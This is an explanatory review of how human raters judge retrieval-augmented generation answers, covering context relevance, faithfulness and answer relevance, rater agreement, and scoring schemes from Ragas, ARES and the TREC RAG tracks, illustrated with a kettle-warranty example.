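# Human ratings of retrieval-augmented answers: context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance

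## What raters of retrieval-augmented answers are asked to judge

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection of documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Companies use RAG for customer support, legal research and searching their own files. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training data, which will not contain last week's price list or a particular firm's contracts. Developers test these systems partly with automatic scores and partly by asking people, known as raters, to judge the quality of the output.

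When a user asks a question, the search component, or retriever, compares it with the documents, which the developers have already cut into short passages, and returns the few passages that match best. The system then puts the question and those passages (collectively, the context) into a prompt, and the model writes the answer. In *ragR*, a paper on a software package for building and testing RAG systems, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) cut their documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,600 characters and retrieved the five closest to each question. They point out that a retriever of this kind always returns its five closest passages, even when none of them is relevant, so only the model can decline to answer.

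Take a shop's support page and a customer who types: "How long is the warranty on this kettle, and does it cover the heating element?" Suppose the retriever returns three passages:

- P1: "The kettle carries a two-year warranty covering all parts."
- P2: "Limescale damage to the heating element is not covered."
- P3: "The company was founded in 1962."

P1 and P2 between them settle the question. P3 is about the right company and is no help at all.

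A rater usually sees the question, the passages, the answer and the rating questions together on screen. The amount of reading varies a lot. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings in five languages from professional raters who were native speakers, and showed them up to five Wikipedia passages per question. In English, the passages came to about 610 words and the answer to about 30. The raters went through each answer one sentence at a time and needed about five and a half minutes per question, even though a language model had highlighted likely evidence for them.

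In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) showed raters each answer with only a page title and a single quotation. The answers came from GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its answers with quotations from web pages. The researchers left out the web address so that raters would assess the quotation instead of researching the topic. Mangold and Hoffmann (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, instead gave two raters the entire research paper that the system had answered from and a twelve-item questionnaire. Each rater took about two and a half hours to rate four answers and complete a follow-up survey.

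Rehman and colleagues also told raters not to use web searches, AI tools or outside knowledge. So a rater who owns the kettle and is sure its warranty lasts three years would still have to judge the answer against P1.

### Why one overall score is not enough

Suppose four systems receive the same three passages and answer as follows:

- A: "Two years. It covers the heating element unless limescale damaged it."
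- B: "The kettle carries a two-year warranty. The company was founded in 1962."
- C: "Two years, including the heating element. Return postage is free."
- D: "The documents do not say."

Asked for a single mark out of five, a rater would probably put A at the top, D at the bottom, and B and C somewhere in the middle. As a verdict that is fair enough. It is not much use to whoever has to fix the systems, because B and C have gone wrong in different ways and the mark looks the same for both. Separate questions bring the difference out:

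| Answer | Context relevance: do the passages suit the question? | Faithfulness: does the answer stay within the passages? | Answer relevance: does the answer address the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly; P3 is useless | Yes | Yes |
| B | Same passages, same rating | Yes; P1 and P3 back both sentences | Half; silent on the heating element, and nobody asked about 1962 |
| C | Same passages, same rating | Partly; no passage mentions postage | Mostly; covers both halves, then adds postage |
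| D | Same passages, same rating | Depends on the rule for refusals | No, under most instructions |

Context relevance is the same for all four answers because it is a judgement of the passages, which were the same for each. B ties with A and ranks ahead of C on faithfulness, but C ranks ahead of B on answer relevance. A strict rater might also mark C down for ignoring the limescale exception in P2. None of the columns records whether an answer is true. Return postage may well be free, but C would still have no basis for promising it.

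The people who design these ratings have not settled on how to score answers like D. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics*, a company blog post about automatic scoring, includes instructions to give "I don't know" the top mark for faithfulness and zero for answer relevance. Rehman and colleagues used only questions that could be answered from their documents, partly to keep refusals out of the study, because a refusal contains no factual statement to check. One example that Cruz Blandón and colleagues published is a Hindi answer reporting that the passages mention no gas for treating cancer, which was counted as faithful and as answering the question directly. D, in the kettle case, is worse than any of these because it is wrong about the documents, two of which (P1 and P2) contain the answer.

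In real data too, answers can do well on one axis and worse on another. Of the English sentences in the ratings that Cruz Blandón and colleagues gathered, 31.5% contradicted the passages or went beyond them, but only 2.2% had nothing to do with the question. These models stayed on topic far more reliably than they stayed within their sources, though they date from 2024 (Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, among others), so the levels are out of date. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a RAG system in commercial use, reports the opposite pattern. Raters scored answers from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.78 for faithfulness, 4.18 for answer relevance and 4.21 for the quality of retrieval. A developer with the first set of results should worry about invented content, while one with the second has more to gain from better passages and more responsive answers.

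Two GopherCite examples reported by Menick and colleagues show how ratings of plausibility and support can differ. One question asked whether websites on the anonymous Tor network get free domains. GopherCite answered that they use pseudo-domain names ending in ".onion" and quoted a page that explained this. Raters judged that the quotation supported the answer but that the answer was not a plausible reply, presumably because it didn't say whether the domains were free. Another question asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team. Raters judged "Castleford" a plausible reply but not a supported one. The quotation mentioned the team but not the river.

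### Which part needs repair

The practical case for separate axes is that a bad answer can start in different parts of the system. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of the kind companies use and sorted its mistakes into sixteen types. Three of their examples line up well with the three axes:

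- A question asked about the financing of two companies, and every top-ranked passage concerned only one of them. The model had no way to answer the other half from its context.
- A question asked for a hospital patient's medical history. The model supplied a history of Parkinson's disease that appears nowhere in the passages.
- A question asked for the facts of a defendant's crimes. The model replied with the verdict and the sentence, both accurate, and left out what the defendant had done.

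Leung and colleagues recommend changing the search when passages are missing, for instance by rewording the query or combining keyword matching with matching by meaning. They suggest checking the answer after the model has written it if the problem is invented content, and filtering the context before it reaches the model if answers miss the point. Applying the wrong remedy wastes effort. If the retriever had failed to find P1, rewording the model's instructions would not have produced the length of the kettle's warranty.

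*Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted errors by whether the context was enough to answer from, a distinction that a count of wrong answers would miss. The larger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5) did very well when the context was sufficient, but when it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often invented content or declined even when the context was sufficient, as in kettle answer D.

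Another way to separate retrieval from writing is to hold one of them fixed. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation exercise backed by the US standards institute NIST, does this in its RAG track. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that gives every participant the same ranked list of passages, so differences between answers have to come from the writing stage. Another task lets participants use their own retrievers. NIST's assessors grade passages for relevance from 0 to 4 and separately judge whether a cited passage supports each sentence. The track also measures how much of the needed information an answer contains, using a mixture of human and automatic work.

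These three ratings don't fully show where an error began, though. Leung and colleagues trace errors to four stages, three of which come before the model writes anything: splitting the documents, searching them, and re-ranking the results. Low context relevance could point to any of those three, and an early error tends to cause others later. Errors are harder to trace in agentic systems, where the model decides what to search for, often several times. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates a sensible search that fails to find the evidence from a search misdirected by the model's faulty reasoning. A rater who sees only the final passages would score both as poor retrieval, even though they need different repairs.

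### Where the three axes come from

Raters were judging answers on criteria close to answer relevance and faithfulness before anyone combined the two with context relevance. In 2022, Menick and colleagues asked raters whether each answer was a "plausible" reply, which is close to answer relevance, and whether the quotation "supported" it, which is close to faithfulness. They did not ask raters about retrieval in general. Their system, GopherCite, passed the user's question straight to Google Search.

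The grouping of context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance dates from 2023 and came from people trying to reduce the need for human raters. The developers of TruLens, an open-source testing tool, presented it in July of that year as the "RAG Triad", according to Snowflake. Later work usually credits two research papers, *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) and *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023). All three frameworks use language models as judges and separately score the context, the answer's faithfulness to it and the answer's relevance to the question.

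Both research teams checked their automatic scores against human judgements. Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events, had ChatGPT write a question and an answer for each, and then made a deliberately worse version for each quality being rated. For faithfulness, the worse answer was written without the page. For answer relevance, they told ChatGPT to give an incomplete answer, and for context relevance, they added loosely related sentences to the passage. Two people picked the better version each time. The two agreed in about 95% of cases on faithfulness and context relevance, and in about 90% on answer relevance.

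The Ragas scores, produced with GPT-3.5, matched the human choice 95% of the time for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The human raters found context relevance about as easy to judge as faithfulness, but the model did worst on it. The test was small, and the researchers had created the differences deliberately, which probably made the raters' job easier than with ordinary output.

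ARES uses human labels to correct its automatic scores. It trains a small judge model to give a yes or no on each axis, then uses human-labelled examples to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the totals. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried sets of 25 to 400 examples and concluded that 150 was the minimum. They also tried replacing the human labels with labels from GPT-4, which worked less well. They could not test faithfulness on most of their datasets because nobody had labelled any invented answers.

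Models are much better now, but researchers still run this kind of check. For *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored the faithfulness of 50 answers to see whether a Ragas judge running on GPT-5.1 could replace them. Rehman and colleagues had two people review 90 answers for the same reason.

The terms have since changed. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, call faithfulness "adherence" and note that others call it "groundedness" or "attribution". For retrieval, Ragas' *List of available metrics* has "context precision" and "context recall" instead of a single score for context relevance.

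### How raters give their answers

In a pointwise rating, the rater judges one answer by itself, usually on a short scale such as 1 to 5 or with a yes or no. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and chooses the better one. Some studies use both. Menick and colleagues, for example, had raters mark whether each of two answers was plausible and whether it was supported, and then say which answer they preferred.

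Most studies use three to five raters, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), though several of the checks on automatic scores used only two. With so few raters, it matters whether they would give the same ratings independently, and the raw percentage of matches can overstate their agreement. Two raters who each passed nine answers in ten at random would match on 82% of them. Researchers therefore report an agreement coefficient, which discounts the matches expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

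## Context relevance: do the retrieved passages suit the question?

One of the passages retrieved for the customer's question about the kettle's warranty is "The company was founded in 1962" (P3). Whether P3 counts as relevant depends on the definition of context relevance. Researchers have used at least four definitions, some under similar names.

### Four definitions

The loosest expectation is that a passage be on the right topic. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this as the usual sense of relevance in research on search engines. The retrieval score in *The Coverage Illusion* also rewards documents for being on topic. P1 and P2 pass easily. P3 passes if the topic is taken to be the company and its products, but not if it is taken to be the warranty.

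A stricter standard is whether the passage helps to answer the question. Rehman and colleagues told their raters to call a passage useful if it meaningfully helped with the question or backed a substantive part of the reference answer (a model answer written in advance). Backing one part of a multi-part answer was enough. P1 and P2 are useful in this sense and P3 isn't. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) instead measures usefulness by how much the model's answer improves over the one it gives with no passages. By that measure, a passage naming the capital of France adds almost nothing for a model that already knows it. A rater can't judge this by reading the passage, so measuring it requires running the model twice, with and without the passage.

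Es and colleagues, who developed Ragas, wanted the context to contain only what the question needs, because long prompts cost more and models tend to overlook material in the middle of them. The original Ragas score is the fraction of sentences in the context that are crucial for the answer. For the three kettle passages, that is two out of three.

The fourth definition is sufficiency, which means that the passages together contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* defines a context as sufficient if at least one plausible answer follows from it. An answer is plausible if it is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. *SURE-RAG* (2026) also treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages, which cannot be judged from any one passage alone.

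The verdicts on the kettle passages come out as follows, taking the topic to be the warranty:

| Passages judged | On topic? | Helps with the answer? | Sentences needed | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | 1 of 1 | Yes, as far as anyone can tell from P1 |
| P2 | Yes | Yes | 1 of 1 | No; the length is missing |
| P3 | No | No | 0 of 1 | No |
| P1, P2 and P3 | Two of the three | Two of the three | 2 of 3 | Yes |

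P2 gets a full score because it contains nothing superfluous, even though it answers only half the question. The Ragas prompt partly guards against this by instructing the model to return "Insufficient Information" if the question seems unanswerable from the context. This adds a test of sufficiency to a score meant to measure whether the context contains superfluous material.

The "yes" for P1 can also mislead. P1 gives a definite answer to both halves of the question (two years, all parts), so a rater who sees only that passage cannot know about the limescale exclusion in P2. Rehman and colleagues used a second label, context recall, that would catch this omission. Their procedure splits the reference answer into statements, and raters mark whether the context supports each one. If the reference answer states that the warranty lasts two years, covers the heating element and excludes limescale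 damage, P1 alone supports two of the three statements. However, context recall requires someone to write reference answers, and nobody has written them for real customers' questions.

Context relevance here means that the retrieved passages contain what the question needs and little else. It combines sufficiency with the economy that Es and colleagues wanted, and these two goals can conflict. A developer who retrieves twenty passages instead of five is more likely to have the answer among them but will almost certainly have more irrelevant text. If raters give one mark for both, a low mark doesn't show whether to retrieve more passages or fewer.

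### Useful or not useful

The simplest human label is a yes or no for each passage. Rehman and colleagues had two raters label each of 450 passages this way, and told them not to infer anything from a passage's position in the search results.

The score they computed from the labels, context precision, depends on the order of the passages. For each useful passage, one calculates the share of useful passages in the list up to and including that one, then averages those shares. With the kettle passages in the order P1, P2, P3, the shares are 1/1 and 2/2, and the score is a perfect 1. With the same labels but the order P3, P1, P2, the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, and the score is about 0.58.

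The first order gets a perfect score even though a third of the context is useless, and adding fifty more passages like P3 at the end would not lower it. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A developer worried about clutter would do better to use the share of passages that raters called useful.

### Counting sub-questions at TREC 2025

Yes-or-no labels suit questions with one or two parts. The TREC 2025 RAG track moved to questions several sentences long, which the organisers generated from clusters of related search queries. In the running example in Upadhyay and colleagues' overview, the user asks about sport's effects on society, especially athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and business. The user also asks how changes in equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. Few passages will cover all of that, and it is hard to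 say how relevant a passage is when it covers only part.

The organisers therefore split each question into sub-questions, which they call sub-narratives. Two OpenAI models drafted the list in turn, and people then reviewed and corrected it. The sports question became nine sub-questions, among them athletes' pay, inclusion, business influences and advances in equipment. NIST's raters graded each passage by how many it addressed:

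- 0: the passage is unrelated to the question
- 1: it gives general information but addresses no sub-question
- 2: it addresses one
- 3: it addresses two or three
- 4: it addresses four or more

Document A, a passage in the sports example, comes from an essay about sport as a mirror of society's values. It received a 2 because it covers only societal impact. Document B, which reads like the introduction to a course, discusses college scholarships, racial integration in several sports, and the influence of money. It received a 4. According to the overview, it covers societal impact, athletes' pay, business, and the popularity of different sports.

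Counting the sub-questions a passage covers replaces one vague judgement with several small ones. Two raters who both give a 3 agree on roughly how much of the question the passage covers, whereas two who both choose "highly relevant" may not. If raters disagree, they can use the list to find the sub-question on which they differ.

The count is also incomplete. Document B spends several lines on Jackie Robinson and other Black athletes who broke into white sports, but the overview doesn't list inclusion among the topics B covers. The omission doesn't affect B's grade, because B had reached four without it. This is another limitation, since a passage covering all nine sub-questions would get the same grade. The models that drafted the lists also marked each sub-question as either vital or merely worthwhile, but a vital one adds no more to the grade than a worthwhile one.

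Depth is harder to judge. Much of Document B lists subjects the course will cover but explains little about them. The organisers also had language models grade the same passages, and told them not to count a passing mention of a sub-question and to deduct one point for some irrelevant material and two for a lot. Document A ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service, so a model following those instructions could reasonably have given it a 1. The scale published for NIST's raters has no such deduction, so some of the gap between human and machine grades may come from the different instructions.

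The scale also depends on how many parts a question has. The kettle question has two, so a passage can score at most 3, while a passage that perfectly answered a one-part question would score 2. Grades are therefore comparable between passages for the same question, but much less so between questions.

For anyone building a RAG system, the biggest omission in grading passages one at a time is overlap between them. Five passages that each score 4 might all address the same four sub-questions and leave the other five untouched. A passage that scores 2 might be the only one to mention equipment, which would make it more useful to the model than a fifth passage repeating the material on pay. The track detects such gaps only later, when it checks the finished answer for the information it should contain.

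### Four awkward cases

Suppose the retriever returns P1 twice, from two copies of the same leaflet. A rater judging one passage at a time will call both copies useful and would give them the same grade on TREC's scale. The second copy adds nothing, and if the system keeps only a fixed number of passages, it may have displaced P2. Es and colleagues intended to penalise redundant material, but their formula does so only if whoever picks out the crucial sentences skips the repeat. Judging whether the whole set is sufficient doesn't reveal the duplicate either, although it would reveal the loss of P2 if the rater had a reference answer to check against.

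A passage can also be on topic but wrong. For example, an out-of-date page, P4, might give the kettle a three-year warranty on all parts. By the definition in *Sufficient Context*, P4 is sufficient by itself because it supports a plausible answer. The definition deliberately allows that answer to be false, so that the label can be used while a system is running, when nobody knows the right answer. Adding P1 makes the context insufficient, because the two passages contradict each other and nothing in them settles which is right. Dates on both pages might make it sufficient again. Adding a true passage to a false one can therefore change a "yes" to a "no", which is reasonable because the rater now knows there is a problem.

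Passages that are useful only in combination cause the most trouble for raters who judge them singly. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the example question "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?" One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives Bong's year of birth as 1969. Neither answers the question alone. The second doesn't mention the film, so a rater who has never heard of Bong may well mark it irrelevant, while a rater who knows he directed the film will mark it useful, even though both are following the same instructions. Showing raters the whole set of passages, or a reference answer, removes most of the problem.

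Automatic judges can run into this as well. In one experiment, *Sufficient Context* used a small model that could not read long contexts, so it cut each context into pieces and counted the whole as sufficient if any one piece was. If the two facts about Bong had landed in different pieces, that rule could have counted their context as insufficient.

The last case is a passage that the model ignored. Kettle answer C promised cover for the heating element despite the limescale exclusion in P2. P2 was still a good passage to retrieve, and the error occurred at the writing stage. If relevance is defined by how much a passage improved the actual answer, however, P2 was worth nothing. Small differences in wording can push a rater towards either view. Rehman and colleagues had their LLM judge decide whether a passage was useful in arriving at the answer, whereas their human raters considered the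 question or the reference answer. The raters' version is safer for assessing the retriever. It is safer still to hide the model's answer from raters, as the *Sufficient Context* team did when labelling their data.

### How much raters disagree, and when it matters

People have disagreed about relevance for as long as it has been measured. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined whether this disagreement undermines comparisons between search systems. The question was pressing for NIST because its TREC results usually relied on one rater's judgments for each search topic. Voorhees had two more people judge a sample of the documents for each of 48 topics from an earlier round of TREC.

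These studies usually measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both raters called relevant divided by the number at least one did. Voorhees found overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 between the original rater and the two others. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) argues that even these figures are too high. The sample contained most of the documents the original rater had called relevant but few of the rest, so it missed many that only a second rater would have accepted. Correcting for this lowers the overlaps to about 0.30 and 0.35.

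Percentages of matching labels would give a very different impression. By the same corrected estimates, the original rater and the first of the others gave the same label to about 91% of all the documents, but nearly all of these were documents they both rejected. They agreed that 4.2% of all the documents were relevant, and a further 8.8% were relevant according to only one of them.

Yet the ranking of the systems hardly changed when Voorhees swapped one rater's judgements for another's. The average correlation between rankings was 0.938 by Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of systems and equals 1 when two rankings are identical. At 0.938, about 97 pairs in 100 kept their order. A strict rater lowers the scores of all the systems, and differences between individual raters tend to average out over dozens of topics. Slides published by NIST report similar results with other evaluation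 measures and with group judgements instead of individual ones.

The documents in that experiment were news articles, and the raters had a written description of what each searcher wanted. RAG systems usually work with short passages and a question that has no such description. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in conditions much closer to those of RAG. They used 43 questions that people had typed into Bing, passages averaging about 30 words, and four grades of relevance. Eight academics who work on search did the rating, with two assigned to each question.

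Overlap with the original grades was only 0.15, but it rose to between 0.45 and 0.48 when the researchers merged the four grades into two. Much of the disagreement was therefore about degree. The ranking of systems again stayed similar, with a tau of 0.897.

Some of the disagreements came from the questions. For "is cdg airport in main paris", two raters agreed that a perfect passage would give the distance or travel time, but one accepted a general remark that the airport is near Paris as partly relevant, while the other wanted travel details. Another question asked about types of a speech disorder that cerebral palsy can cause. One rater imagined it came from a patient's sibling who wondered what the future held. The other, who rejected nearly every passage, imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types.

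Raters also disagreed about passages that didn't name their subject. For a question about whether goldfish grow, some passages referred to the fish only as "it" or "they". A rater who assumed the passage was about goldfish could call it perfectly relevant, while a rater who required it to make sense by itself could not. RAG systems produce passages like this whenever they split a document between a name and the pronoun that refers to it, so rating instructions should cover them.

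The rankings were stable except for some of the newer systems, especially those built on large language models or trained to imitate them, which moved up or down a good deal under the new judgements. The best systems also scored about as well against the original judgements as the new human raters did. When systems are that close to the limit set by human disagreement, a small lead may only mean that one of them matches the first rater's preferences more closely.

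A team choosing between two retrievers on a few hundred questions can probably rely on a clear difference, even if its raters often disagree. It should be much more cautious about using one rater's grade to decide why a particular answer failed, because that grade isn't averaged with others. In TREC 2025, a comparison of automatic and human grades on 22 questions showed a similar pattern. No automatic grader in the track's relevance-judging task had an agreement coefficient with NIST's raters above 0.21, which is low. But when the grades of several models were combined to rank whole systems, the rankings closely followed the human ones, though the match was much looser on individual questions. That comparison was between people and models, so it doesn't show how well two people would have agreed on the sub-question scale.

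Raters agree more readily when the question is narrow and the label is simple. In *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (2024), three raters gave yes-or-no labels to ten passages for each of 50 factual questions and were unanimous on 351 of the 500 passages. They judged about 30% of the passages relevant, and three people saying yes at random at that rate would be unanimous on only about 185. After a specialist reviewed the split decisions, the number of relevant passages rose by six. The two raters in the study by Rehman and colleagues, who had a written protocol and reference answers, agreed even more often, on more than 95% of passages.

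### Human labels of sufficiency

Labels for whole sets of passages are much scarcer than labels for single passages. For *Sufficient Context*, people labelled whether the context was sufficient to answer each of 115 questions. The researchers deliberately made the set hard, often including passages that named the right person or place without giving the answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched the human label in 93% of cases. Checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the context matched it in 81%. Because the set is so small, that is a difference of only 14 questions.

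The rules behind the labels are stricter than everyday reading. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a context that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali takes a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Many raters would have assumed France from the first sentence alone, so a team that wants labels of this kind has to teach the rule with examples.

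Chen and colleagues avoided much of the labelling by constructing their cases. They started with contexts known to be sufficient, then removed a needed passage, replaced it with a related one, or changed the question. With the *Parasite* passages, asking where the director was born, instead of when, makes the same context insufficient. They also found that careless construction makes the task far too easy. Counting shared words ranked the answerable question higher 99% of the time when the unanswerable questions had nothing to do with the passage, but only 57% of the time, close to guessing, when people had written them specifically about the passage. Similarly, high agreement among human raters on trial passages that are obviously off topic shows little about how they will handle related but insufficient passages.

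Even an accurate sufficiency label is a poor guide to whether the answer will be right. The leading models tested in *Sufficient Context* answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Sometimes they could produce the answer without the passages, or produce part of it and take the rest from the passages. Sometimes the question was yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. A model given only P2 might correctly guess that the kettle has a two-year warranty, since many appliances do, but the rater should still mark the context insufficient.

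## Faithfulness: does the answer stay within the passages?

Es and colleagues define an answer as faithful if a reader can infer its claims from the retrieved passages. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, which is whether the claims are true. To judge correctness, someone has to compare the claims with the facts or a reference answer.

Suppose the kettle's warranty really does last two years and the shop really does pay for return postage. P4 is the out-of-date page that gives a three-year warranty. All four combinations can then occur:

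| Answer | Context | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The warranty lasts two years." | P1, P2 and P3 | Yes | Yes |
| "The warranty lasts three years." | P4 only | Yes | No |
| "Return postage is free." | P1, P2 and P3 | No | Yes |
| "The warranty lasts five years." | P1, P2 and P3 | No | No |

The three-year answer is wrong because the collection contains an old page. Removing that page would fix the error, but changing the model's instructions would not help.

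The answer about postage is harder to mark down because it would help the customer. Correct but unsupported answers like this can be common, and a check of correctness alone would pass them. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* examined a system working in five languages and found that up to 47% of the answers that exactly matched the reference answer were not supported by any retrieved passage.

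The argument for marking down an answer that adds true but unsupported claims is that the model could easily have been wrong. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts unsupported claims as errors even when they might be true, since models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. It gives the possibly true claims an extra tag, so developers who don't mind true additions can leave them out of the count.

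Faithfulness is also easier to judge than truth, because everything the rater needs is on the screen. Cruz Blandón and colleagues defined it as whether the context backs the answer "regardless of your world knowledge".

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) asked raters to put "according to the document" in front of the answer and judge whether the result is accurate. "According to P1, the kettle's warranty lasts two years" passes this check, but "According to P1, return postage is free" does not. The check is the core of their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

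Formally, a sentence is attributable to a source if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to the source, [sentence]" with a chosen level of confidence. This hearer is idealised, and real raters differ in what they know and how strict they are, so Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each answer and took the majority verdict.

Raters can apply the test only to a complete claim, and "Two years." is not one. They first have to use the question to interpret it as "The kettle's warranty lasts two years." If an answer contains a pronoun that could refer to several things, it may not make a clear claim. Rashkin and colleagues therefore asked raters whether they understood the answer before showing them the source, because raters who could see the source were likely to use it to fill in what the answer left unclear.

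Raters then gave a yes or no for the whole answer. They gave a no if even one detail was unsupported, the wording was misleading, or important context was left out.

One experiment gives good reason to think the test measures what it should. The researchers trained some models to answer with the source document and others without it. Raters found 87% to 88% of the understandable answers attributable when the model had seen the document, and 22% to 25% when it had not.

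Human-written replies can also score low on faithfulness. In one set of conversations, only about 16% of them were attributable to the Wikipedia text supplied to the writers. One reply to a question about Kentucky began by mentioning that the writer's parents came from there. That is fine in conversation, so a low faithfulness score is a fault only when the answer is supposed to stick to its sources.

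### How much text to judge at once

A designer has to decide whether raters judge the whole answer, each sentence, each claim or a stretch of words. The choice can change the score a good deal even when the rater's opinion stays the same. Kettle answer C reads: "Two years, including the heating element. Return postage is free." If a rater accepts everything except the postage, the results are:

| Unit | What the rater does | Result for answer C |
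|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Decides whether everything follows from the passages | Fail |
| Sentence | Judges each sentence separately | 1 of 2 supported |
| Claim | Judges the length, the heating element and the postage separately | 2 of 3 supported |
| Span | Marks the unsupported words | 4 of 10 words marked |

Giving the whole answer a single verdict is quick and catches errors that arise from combining statements. Rashkin and colleagues point out that two parts of a summary can each match the source but together give a false impression, for instance if the summary puts events in the wrong order. But an answer with one slip fails just as an entirely invented one does, and longer answers have more chances to fail.

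Rashkin and colleagues compared sentence-by-sentence judgements with a single verdict per summary in a trial on 200 news summaries. Raters took an average of 258 seconds per summary when judging each sentence and 204 when giving a single verdict, and they found the sentence-level task harder. The two methods matched expert verdicts about equally well and ranked the models in the same order. The trial was small, with five to ten raters per method and expert verdicts on only 50 summaries, but it suggests that one verdict per answer is enough for comparing systems. Sentence-level judgements may still be worth the extra time for a team looking for errors to fix.

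Claims are a finer unit. For the Ragas score, a language model breaks the answer into short statements, and the score is the fraction that the passages support. Cruz Blandón and colleagues regard individual facts as the ideal unit but note that studies usually use sentences because of cost. Splitting an answer also takes judgement. If someone treats "Two years, including the heating element" as one claim instead of two, answer C's score falls from 2 in 3 to 1 in 2.

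Marking spans shows which words in an answer are unsupported. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 answers, business descriptions and news summaries from six models, and had raters highlight every unsupported span. The raters classified each span as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. In the kettle case, "three years" would be an evident conflict with P1, and calling the warranty "generous" would probably be a subtle baseless addition.

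One example concerns a question about preparing for an ultrasound. According to the passage, 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Raters marked this as an evident conflict, but a person giving one verdict on the whole answer could easily have missed it because both numbers appear in the passage.

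### All the passages or only the cited one

Many RAG systems add citations to their sentences, so the designer can ask raters to compare a sentence with the whole context or only with the passage it cites. The second judgement is called support.

The first sentence of answer C shows the difference. If it cites P1, which covers "all parts", a rater who sees only P1 will find it fully supported. A rater who also sees P2 will notice that the answer leaves out the limescale exclusion, and may mark it down. Checking citations one at a time involves less reading but misses omissions like this.

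Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe how TREC scored support. Raters chose one of three levels, and each level carried a weight:

- full support (1): the passage backs all the information in the sentence
- partial support (0.5): the passage backs some of it but not the rest
- no support (0): the passage backs none of it

A sentence without a citation automatically counted as having no support. The track then calculated two scores for each answer:

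- weighted precision = total weight ÷ number of citations judged
- weighted recall = total weight ÷ number of sentences in the answer

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The passage cited for the first partly supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The total weight is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5. Precision falls when a system adds citations that don't support its sentences, and recall also falls when it leaves sentences uncited.

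Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, far more than NIST had the resources to check, so raters judged only the first. The order of the citations can therefore change the rating. The second sentence of answer A, "It covers the heating element unless limescale damaged it", needs both P1 and P2, so it is rated as only partially supported whichever is cited first, even though it follows completely from the context.

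The TREC 2025 RAGTIME track, in which systems write reports from news stories in four languages, has a stricter rule. A sentence counts as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it by itself, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026). Partial support gets no credit, because the label doesn't show which part of the sentence lacks evidence.

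The rule discourages systems from adding loosely related citations, because each one is another chance for the sentence to fail. But it also penalizes sentences that combine sources. Answer A's second sentence would fail even if it cited both P1 and P2, because neither passage is enough alone. Two shorter sentences, one about the heating element citing P1 and one about limescale citing P2, would both pass. A system's score can therefore change with its writing style even when its faithfulness doesn't.

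RAGTIME's published scores are based on both human and model judgements. Because of an assignment error, raters received only 17,071 of the 25,032 sentence–document pairs, and Lawrie and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to label the rest.

### Hard cases

Answer A is faithful to the context only if raters are allowed to draw inferences. Its second sentence isn't in any passage; it combines the general cover in P1 with the exclusion in P2. Such inferences are common in the English data gathered by Cruz Blandón and colleagues, where raters classed 41% of sentences as logical conclusions from the passages and only 9% as direct paraphrases. They rejected another 10% for faulty reasoning. Raters told to look for matching wording would misjudge many of these sentences.

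Answer C's claim about postage is easier to judge, because it is unfaithful under any of the definitions above. Niu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model claims without any basis that a restaurant takes credit cards.

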